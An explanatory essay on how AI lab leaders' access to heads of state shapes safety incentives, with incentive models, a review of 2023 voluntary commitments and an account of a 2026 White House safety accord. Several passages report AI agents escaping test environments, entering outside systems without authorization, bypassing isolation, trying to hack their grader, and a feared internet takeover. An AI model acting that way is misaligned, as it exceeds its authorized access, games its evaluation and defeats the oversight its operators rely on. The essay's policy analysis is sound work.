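# How proximity between AI developers and state leadership changes lab safety incentives

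## What access to a head of state means and how it can change a lab's incentives

Leaders of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) deal directly with presidents, prime ministers and ruling families. They dine with them, take their phone calls, advise them, sell to their armies and, in a few countries, serve on boards with them. Governments want the technology for defense and economic growth, while the companies want chips, electricity, customers and acceptable rules. Many of these companies have also promised to keep their models from causing serious harm, which takes time and money that a competitor might spend on getting ahead.

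Observers disagree about how closeness to a head of state affects a company's incentives to be careful. Some think a president or prime minister can get companies to make safety promises that none would make alone. Others think closeness mainly intensifies competition between companies, lets them weaken the rules that apply to them, or puts them under the control of a state with its own priorities. Both groups can be right, because each view concerns a different part of a company's decision about how careful to be.

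Access means a direct channel from a company's leader to a head of state or government, through meetings, phone calls, an advisory post, public office or a contract. A state can also open a channel itself by buying part of a company. A frontier lab, or lab, is a company that builds the most capable AI models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), used the term similarly when it called Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI "frontier AI companies". Nvidia is a borderline case because it develops AI systems but mainly sells the chips that labs use to train and run their models. It is relevant here because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spoken more openly than most about his direct access to President Donald Trump.

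### The forms of access

The weakest forms of access rest on one person's goodwill, and the strongest bind the company and the state as institutions.

A group meeting with a head of state doesn't commit anyone to anything. On September 4, 2025, Trump hosted a White House dinner for technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. *Trump Hosts Zuckerberg, Cook, More at White House Dinner* (Crouse, 2025) described guests thanking the president for his support of American innovation. A guest at such a dinner speaks in front of rivals and leaves with no particular claim on the host.

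Huang was not at that dinner. People who spoke to The Wall Street Journal said that he prefers to meet one-on-one, and he has a private line to Trump. *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026) quotes him as saying that the president "calls me in the middle of the night" to talk about jobs, reindustrialization, national security or winning. Trump also had Air Force One pick Huang up in Alaska on the way to a state visit to China.

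An advisory post adds a title and a standing role. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named the first thirteen members of a council on science and technology, including Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin. The announcement gave the council two subjects, American leadership in science and technology, and what new technologies mean for workers. It did not mention AI safety.

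Through public office, one person can lead both a company and a state, or come close to it. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of G42, an AI company there. The Abu Dhabi Media Office reported that he led the board's year-end review of 2025 and that the board includes Brad Smith of Microsoft, which is a minority shareholder in G42.

On July 14, 2025, CDAO awarded the four labs named above contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) for military, intelligence and office work. That is a small sum for firms of this size. OpenAI was reportedly seeking new money in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, 7,000 times the contract's maximum value (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If such a contract influences a lab, the money probably matters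 less than the standing it brings and the further business it may lead to.

A state shareholding gives the government a financial stake in the company and sometimes a vote. The Chinese lab DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in June 2026. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, with no votes and a five-year wait before they could sell. Only China's national AI fund invested directly and kept its votes, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. But a vote doesn't guarantee control, and Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, more than any other backer. A source told Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that this would keep him in charge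 of the firm's direction. The state's presence grew in October, when some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions invested in a further round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

The US government could also come to own part of a lab. OpenAI has discussed giving it a 5 percent stake, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. At the valuation OpenAI sought in September, the stake would be worth about $70 billion. The government would profit from the lab's growth while deciding how tightly to regulate it. Huang told Boak that he was not sure what government ownership was meant to achieve.

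This ordering is rough. A ruler who chairs a company has more say in it than a ministry that buys its software, and a late-night phone call may have more influence than a seat on a council of up to 24 people. Much of the contact between labs and presidents also goes through other officials. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, after which the company took down its latest models, Fable and Mythos. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* adds that Amazon had brought its concerns about safety at Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so a company can use its access against another company. Labs can also lose access when officials leave. By that month, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two architects of the administration's AI policy, had stepped back or were about to go, and a lab that relied on them for access would have had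 to rebuild it with their successors.

A president also can't deliver everything a lab wants. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* points out that efforts to override individual states' AI laws have repeatedly failed, even though the AI industry has allies in the White House.

### Three tests for a safety commitment

A safety commitment is a promise to test, secure, restrict or delay a model to prevent harm. Labs usually gather their main commitments in a safety framework, a set of rules they write and publish on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. For example, if a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the rules might require stronger security before anyone outside the lab can use the model.

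The leader who announces such a promise and the lab that makes it both look responsible as soon as it is announced, whether or not anything changes afterwards. Readers can better judge the promise by asking whether it is new, whether it requires the lab to give something up, and whether anyone outside the lab checks it.

Suppose a lab promises a president that it will spend four weeks testing every new model for hacking ability before release. The promise adds nothing if the lab's safety framework already required four weeks. Even if the requirement is new, the lab gives up nothing if its marketing and engineering staff need that long to prepare a launch anyway. The promise is a sacrifice only if the lab loses time, money or customers it would otherwise have kept, for example because a rival launches during those weeks and signs up the lab's customers. And unless someone outside the lab can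 see the tests, it could stop after two weeks without outsiders knowing.

A promise can be strong in one respect and weak in another. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, provides for outside evaluators but is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A promise can also matter even if it requires nothing new at first. A lab that promises to continue its current practices gives up nothing today, but the promise may seriously constrain it a year later, when a competitor has pulled ahead and the lab wants to cut its testing short.

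### The lab's choice as an inequality

A lab deciding whether to do a little more safety work has to weigh what the work would save against what it would cost. A simple inequality can represent that choice. It is only an illustration, with numbers invented to show whether each consideration favors more safety work or less.

Take one unit of safety effort, such as an extra month of testing. It lowers the chance of an accident by *a*, and it lowers the lab's chance of being first to the next big advance by *d*. It also changes the lab's chance of keeping the leader's favor by *g*, which can be positive, negative or zero. Let *L* be the lab's own loss in an accident, *F* the value of the leader's favor and *V* the prize for being first. The lab makes the effort if

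*aL* + *gF* > *dV*

In the starting case, a lab's caution makes no difference to any leader, so *g* = 0. The effort cuts the chance of an accident by 8 percentage points (*a* = 0.08), and an accident would cost the lab 300, in any unit of money. The expected saving is 0.08 × 300 = 24. The effort also cuts the chance of being first by 20 percentage points (*d* = 0.2), and the prize is worth 100, so the expected cost is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The lab makes the effort because the saving exceeds the cost, but only by 4. The table changes one consideration at a time.

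| What changes | Gain from the effort (*aL* + *gF*) | Cost of the effort (*dV*) | Does the lab make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 20 | Yes |
| The leader rewards caution (*g* = 0.1, *F* = 100) | 24 + 10 = 34 | 20 | Yes |
| The prize grows (*V* = 150) | 24 | 30 | No |
| The lab gets a shield from blame (*L* = 150) | 12 | 20 | No |
| The leader punishes caution (*g* = −0.1, *F* = 100) | 24 − 10 = 14 | 20 | No |

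Each of the four changes matches one view about access. People who expect access to produce safety commitments assume that the leader rewards caution, for instance by giving careful labs more access than careless ones.

Race dynamics are the pressure to cut safety effort because a rival may get ahead. This pressure rises with *V*, what the winner stands to gain, which is why some people expect access to a head of state to entrench the race. A leader who promises the front-runner contracts, power plants and help with foreign sales raises *V*, even without opposing safety.

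The shield from blame is part of the view that access leads to regulatory capture, in which an industry turns public rules toward its own interest and away from the public's. If a lab persuades a leader to weaken liability rules or soften inspections, the lab loses half as much from an accident as before, while the damage to everyone else stays the same. The lab takes that damage into account only to the extent that courts, customers or governments make it pay, which is why *L* stands for the lab's own loss and not the total harm.

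In the last row, the leader wants a model quickly or without the maker's restrictions, and treats caution as obstruction. People who fear that access puts labs under state control often cite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

With the other starting numbers held fixed, the lab drops the effort once the prize passes 120 or its own loss falls below 250. It starts close enough to these thresholds that a small change can reverse its decision. Real access would probably change several numbers at once. If the leader rewards caution and also raises the prize to 150, the lab still makes the effort, because the gain of 34 is above the 30 it requires. If the leader also shields the lab from blame, the gain falls to 22 and the lab drops the effort. So even solid proof that a leader rewards caution would not settle whether access makes a lab more careful.

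The inequality treats *d* as fixed, but *d* depends on what rivals do. If a leader persuades every lab to test for an extra month, none of them loses its place, and *d* falls toward zero. The inequality also assumes that the leader can see the effort. A president sees a signing ceremony far more easily than a month of testing, and if signing is enough to win the favor, the lab can get it without doing the testing. Its decision about whether to test is then back at 24 against 20, as it was without the leader. This is another reason to ask whether a commitment requires a lab to give something up and whether an outsider checks it.

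In real cases, it is hard to tell even whether some of these terms are positive or negative. The June 2026 export controls show that the US government can do a lab great harm, so good relations with it are very valuable. But the controls don't show that the government punishes caution. They were prompted by security concerns, and a lab could as easily conclude that it should have taken more care.

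### Why cause is hard to show

If a lab loosens its safety framework six months after its chief executive joins a president's advisory council, the council may not be the cause. Leaders invite companies that are already powerful, and powerful companies differ from others in many ways that affect safety. Scientific American counted at least nine billionaires and one university researcher among the thirteen people Trump named to his council. A powerful company may loosen its rules because it has more to gain from being first, and it might have done so even if its chief executive had never met the president. Isolating the effect of access requires a comparison with an equally powerful lab that has none, and such labs are scarce. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Trump left Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, off the council, which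 made them look like candidates for this comparison. But in June 2026 Altman was photographed talking with Trump at a meeting of leaders during the G7 summit in France, which suggests he had access without a council seat.

Causation may also run the other way. A lab that has already decided to move fast needs a president's support more, and may seek it out.

Access is also hard to measure because the contacts that matter most are often private. Shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Altman told him in a 25-minute call that the industry would achieve artificial general intelligence, technology that matches human intelligence, during Trump's term. The public knows about the call because three unnamed people described it to reporters, whose account The Japan Times (2025) carried. Huang is the only source for what is known of his late-night calls. He did not list safety among the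 topics, but he may have left some out. A researcher who measured access by guest lists would have scored Huang low for the September 2025 dinner, even though by his own account he had better access than an invitation would have given him.

Events make the effect of access harder to isolate, since the same accident can prompt both a meeting with a head of state and a promise from a lab. Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures. Those failures also gave the labs their own reasons to promise more, including worried customers and bad press. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman, meanwhile, was saying that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".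 That promise was not part of the Accord and may have cost OpenAI more. Anyone who credits the president with OpenAI's signature has to explain why the hacking and bad press would not have been enough to secure it.

Better evidence would come from moments when access changed for reasons unrelated to the lab's conduct, such as an election, or from drafts of a text written before and after the companies spoke to the leader. One such pair is the order on testing AI models that Trump decided not to sign in May 2026 and the order he signed in June, which cut the period for voluntary government review from 90 days to 30. *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes the lobbying behind the May decision, and *Trump signs AI order after delay* (Semafor, 2026) compares the two orders. They are good evidence of how access affected a government's rule, but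 much weaker evidence of what happened inside the labs, which make the decisions about testing.

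## The view that access produces safety commitments

The best argument that access makes labs safer is that a president can help competing labs commit to the same precautions. Competition can lead every lab to skip a month of testing that each would have accepted if the others had done the same. A president is one of the few people who can bring the heads of these labs together and ask each of them, in front of the others, for the same promise. If they all make and keep it, no lab has to fear being the only careful one.

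A joint promise can change a lab's decision even if the lab mostly distrusts its rivals. In the inequality, a lab competing for a prize of 150 skipped the extra month of testing because the cost of 30 exceeded the saving of 24. If every lab promises the president to do the extra month, the cost is zero when the rivals keep their word, because the lab loses no ground, and still 30 when they break it. A lab that puts the chance of rivals keeping their word at *p* expects a cost of 30 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 24 once *p* is above 0.2. With a prize of 300, *p* has to be above 0.6, so labs have a greater need for some way to check on each other when the prize is larger.

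Jensen Huang of Nvidia has come closest to stating this view in public. After signing the Accord, Huang said that developers were "moving together as one" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Huang also made a different argument, that "safety is how trust is earned" (quoted in Basu). But if customers reward safety, a lab has a reason to be careful whether or not a president asks. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, but called the Accord only "a start".

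### What came of the 2023 commitments

The Biden White House collected such promises before Trump did. In July 2023 it secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

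*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no items taken word for word from the text of the commitments. It counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

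The average company earned 53 percent of the points. OpenAI came top with 83 percent and Apple bottom with 13 percent. The averages for the eight commitments differ even more:

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
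| Share information about dangers with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models in tests to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Secure the model weights | 23% (17% in the abstract) |

The promise to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, scored lowest. It is also one of the most important, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this promise, which differ only in the score for Palantir, a maker of data software. Palantir is one of 11 companies with no points in the lower average and has full marks in the higher one. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points. Meta and Nvidia, which both later signed the Accord, earned none.

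These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company with good security has reason not to describe it in detail. Meta may have guarded its weights despite its score of zero, but a rival deciding whether to trust Meta's promise had no public evidence to rely on, and a joint promise works only if the labs believe each other.

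The companies scored highest on promises that required little of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which customers would want to know anyway. The score for marking audio and images was high partly because half of the companies made no models that produce them and could satisfy the items without doing anything. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models directly.

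It is also unclear how much of the good conduct resulted from the promises. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fit the commitments better. If they are right, the White House may mostly have obtained commitments from companies that would have behaved well anyway.

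In the month of the first signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. It later published technical guidance, partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Its six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other companies. They were also large and well funded, so the gap doesn't show that the guidance worked. The forum does show that rivals kept cooperating on safety after they left the White House.

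The Biden White House never set up a way to monitor the commitments. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place with nobody in charge of them.

### How the Accord came about

By September 2026, several labs had disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. Mascellino recounts that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Duball traces the push for new safety measures to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the OpenAI model responsible for the break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

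Trump had political reasons to respond. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentioned these figures together with the midterm elections, which were then five weeks away.

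The idea for the Accord came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who began thinking about it at a White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, according to a source cited by Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg pitched it at the dinner and then drafted it. Trump and the companies signed it the following week.

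*Anthropic's Dario Amodei to have White House dinner with Trump* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Trump personally invited Amodei to a private dinner on Sunday, September 27, their first one-on-one meeting, after Amodei missed the state dinner because of a scheduling conflict. When Anthropic first proposed such a meeting months earlier, some people advised against it because, a senior official said, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. Amodei's opponents also sent the White House a document accusing him of "a long record of attacking Trump".

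Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development two weeks before the dinner, and Trump had rejected it. Hours before the dinner, Trump said that he and Amodei would discuss the idea, and added, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win'" (Constantin, 2026, *“Let’s go and let’s win”: Trump dined with Anthropic’s Amodei*). Two days later, Amodei signed a text that did not include a slowdown.

The signing followed a White House lunch that Trump hosted with House Speaker Mike Johnson on Tuesday, September 29. *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the guest list had 31 names, that Huang and Elon Musk sat on either side of the president, and that Amodei raised safety concerns during the talks. Six executives signed: Amodei, Huang, Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Attending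 did not always lead to a commitment. Microsoft and Amazon were at the lunch but did not sign, though both had signed in 2023.

One chief executive wrote the text and another wanted it to go further, while Trump talked about winning, so this history doesn't suggest that a president pulled reluctant labs toward caution. Trump mainly provided the occasion. That may still have been essential, because it is hard to imagine Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's president signing a document from Meta within a week if Zuckerberg had just emailed it to them.

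### What the companies signed

The Accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It says that companies that train and release frontier models should set up four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems found. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

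A company that does none of this faces no penalty. Before the text of the Accord came out, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that Johnson had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fall short. But the text created no new legal requirements, and Trump announced no means of enforcement. He called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

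The Accord leaves room for a law. Its signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). This clause could strengthen a voluntary promise. A lab that expects Congress to turn the four layers into law has a reason to build them early, and a lab that wants to avoid a law has a reason to show that none is needed. But both reasons depend on a law being likely, and neither Trump nor Johnson made it look likely on the day of the signing. Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology, and Johnson said that progress in AI had made Congress's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

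Outside experts disagreed about the Accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race dynamics would reduce the risks. Pascal's objection is the most damaging to the case for access, because a joint promise is supposed to change race dynamics. Zuckerberg replied to such critics that the Accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do".

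### The dates set in December

The companies had signed without any deadlines. In mid-October the administration's new AI task force adopted its charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On December 3 the task force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the six companies and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

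| Due | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

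As of December 6, 2026, none of these dates had fallen due, so nobody can yet say whether the companies will keep them.

According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed to" having minimum standards but only "will aim to" have the board committee meet. The statement also refers to monitoring models in "critical areas", but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that nobody has defined these areas or set a deadline for fully implementing the safeguards. Faisal adds that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. Unlike its 2023 predecessor, then, the Accord has officials who follow it up and a regular channel for doing so.

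### Whether the Accord is new, costly and open to checking

Critics can reasonably argue that much of the Accord was not new. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already promised some of the steps or were already taking them in some form, and Deutscher writes that the top labs already had similar guardrails. Five of the Accord's six signatories, all except xAI, had also signed the earlier commitments. By the end of 2024, all five had published enough to earn the 2023 study's points for internal and external testing of their models. Some labs had also made promises under state and European rules.

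The same study found that, among those five companies, only Google had shown that it had a trust and safety team with adequate resources or real authority. The Accord's internal team has a narrower job, but if it has the power to make engineers fix problems, it would be an advance for the other four, unless they have built such teams since 2024. Auditing a lab's controls could also reveal problems that testing its models would miss. If testers found that a model can write malicious code, for example, an auditor would check whether the lab's monitoring would have caught the model doing so and whether anyone would have responded. The Accord also brought in xAI, which had made no such promises to the Biden White House, although it did sign international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

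Supporters can also reply that the dates and the joint deadline for hiring auditors came only after the signing. That is true, and the 65 days between the signing and the December meeting compare well with 2023, when no follow-up was planned. The timing is weaker evidence that the president's involvement caused the change, because the security incidents might have led some labs to hire auditors anyway. But the labs would probably not have all agreed to the same date on their own, so the common deadline is the best evidence so far that access contributed something to safety that the labs' separate incentives would not have.

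The Accord does much worse on sacrifice, because its signatories did not agree to delay a model, to test for a minimum time or to stop at any level of danger. An auditor's fee is trivial for companies of this size. The larger cost would come if an auditor found a serious weakness and the lab held back a profitable model to fix it. The Accord calls on board committees to make sure that companies fix the problems they identify, but it sets no time limit, so a lab could release the model first and fix the weakness afterwards.

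The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Halting a rollout delays a lab's product and may lose it customers, and OpenAI did it before there was an Accord to comply with. It may have hoped to make a good impression at the White House, but the hacking incidents and the lawsuit that followed them were reason enough to halt the rollout.

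A joint promise removes a lab's fear of being the only careful one among its rivals only if it covers the steps that slow a lab down. Every company can hire an auditor by December 31 without losing ground to the others. But no one promised the month of extra testing, so the Accord has so far left *d*, the term in the inequality for the ground a lab loses by being careful, about where it was.

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in outside checking but leaves the companies with a great deal of control. Each company hires its own auditor and writes the minimum standards for its own controls. The standards are due a month after the auditor is hired, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have little to audit against. A lab that wanted an easy pass could set low standards and meet them. A common standard would make this harder, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop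 one. Deutscher mentions one candidate, a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025, though several prominent AI companies also gave input on it.

The five December commitments don't include a promise to publish an audit or a date for finishing one. Under the Accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish what they did to meet each promise and, ideally, what they would not have done without it. If the auditors' findings stay inside each company, the labs will have little more basis for trusting each other than they had in 2023. Trump's remarks on the day of the signing were also discouraging. He told reporters that it is "very hard" to have somebody come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex.

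## The view that access entrenches the race

The Accord did not ask any lab to slow down, and people who believe that access entrenches the race would have expected as much. Their argument has four premises:

1. Heads of government want their country to lead in AI.
2. A lab can win a leader's favor by promising to extend that lead.
3. Favor brings electricity, land, chips and contracts.
4. Most of these benefits go to whichever lab is ahead.

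If all four are true, the leader raises *V*, the prize for being first, for every lab. The argument depends on the fourth premise. For example, if a president gives every lab the same cheap electricity, finishing first is worth no more than before.

### What Trump offered the labs

Trump has left little doubt about the first premise. When a reporter asked him on September 13, 2026, whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On the day of the Accord, he said that the contest would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. His administration had already made this idea policy in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*,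 which recommended more than 90 federal actions.

Stargate is the best example of the exchange in the second and third premises. Trump announced the project at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, with Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The companies planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years on American data centers for OpenAI. The money was private, but Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the project get electricity. Altman told Trump that the companies could not have done it without him.

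That gave Trump too much credit. The Information had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate, and builders were already working on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, when Trump took office. He may have sped the project up, but OpenAI had decided to build on this scale before he could offer it anything.

The fourth premise has less support. Trump singled out one lab's project when he announced Stargate, and Musk, who runs a competing lab, immediately claimed that its backers did not have the money. But most of the government's help since then has been open to competing labs too. The Action Plan recommended faster permits for data centers and power plants, and federal land to build them on, without reserving either for the leading lab. The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts had the same ceiling for all four labs.

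Help that goes to all labs can still increase the danger, because they can then build more powerful models sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. The Action Plan also recommended research into how models work internally and how to control them, as well as government testing for national security risks. The plan's effect on safety therefore depends partly on whether that research keeps up with the development of more powerful models.

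### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the pressure to cut corners on safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and *m*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

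A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team values the rival's safe win as much as its own when *e* is 0, and no more than a disaster when *e* is 1.

The number *m* represents how much capability matters compared with caution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that when *m* is high, a team probably has to give up only a small share of its score to reach a given level of safety.

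Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With *n* teams, the model then has an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own, in which every team chooses

*s* = *m*/(*ne*)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The reasoning behind it takes only a few steps. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same *s*, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *x*. The cut raises its chance of winning by *x*/*m*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e*, but only if the AI is safe, so on average it is worth *se*. The expected gain is therefore *xse*/*m*. Against this, the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in that case it has added *x* to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is *x*/*n*. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, and solving for *s* gives the formula.

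| Teams (*n*) | Importance of capability (*m*) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety level (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

With two teams, doubling enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 1 halves safety and raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. These percentages are not forecasts, but they show why it matters how a president talks about the race. In a contest with no second place, *e* is 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries in a similar way, giving the safe loser 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. Its full title suggests that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium, but whether it does depends partly on *W*. Trump's remark implies the highest possible value. If Americans could still buy medicines that a Chinese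 AI had discovered, *W* would be lower.

Rivalry between countries also differs from rivalry between labs. A president who only wants an American company to win has no reason to make OpenAI more averse to losing to Anthropic. Patriotic talk could even lower enmity among American labs while raising it toward Chinese ones.

The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* also reports, as a surprising result, that danger rises as teams learn more about each other. A team that knows a rival is close behind can see that even a little caution might make it lose the race. This is a reason for labs to be careful about what they share outside the Accord's audits. It doesn't count against the auditors, who are supposed to assess a lab's safety controls, not its place in the race.

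The model leaves out much of what a head of state can change. The prize is fixed at 1, so contracts and power plants can't make it bigger. Teams can't buy capability or negotiate, safety doesn't win them customers, and they choose their safety level only once. If government support made differences in capability matter more, *m* would rise and the teams would choose more safety, the opposite of what the argument about access predicts.

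Newer models allow for more than one outcome. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes Amodei's proposal to slow down as a game between two firms that can change speed at any time. In the game, the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. When the danger is moderate, both racing and slowing down can be equilibria. Faster safety research makes slowing down more likely, but even research that moves almost as fast as AI development doesn't rule out a race.

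*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler game between two developers. If both are safe, each receives a payoff of 59. If only one is safe, it receives 5.4, while the unsafe one receives 121.6 unless a disaster wipes out its winnings. If both are unsafe, each receives 68, again unless there is a disaster. When developers must be either always safe or always unsafe, both choose to be unsafe if the chance of disaster is below about 52 percent, and both choose safety if it is above about 92 percent. Between those levels, each does best by copying the other, and a joint promise to a president could help most in this range.

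### The labs ask to slow down

The second premise implies that labs should promise a president speed. In September 2026 several of them publicly asked for the opposite.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

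He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He also argued that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice America's lead, though he could expect Trump to object that it would.

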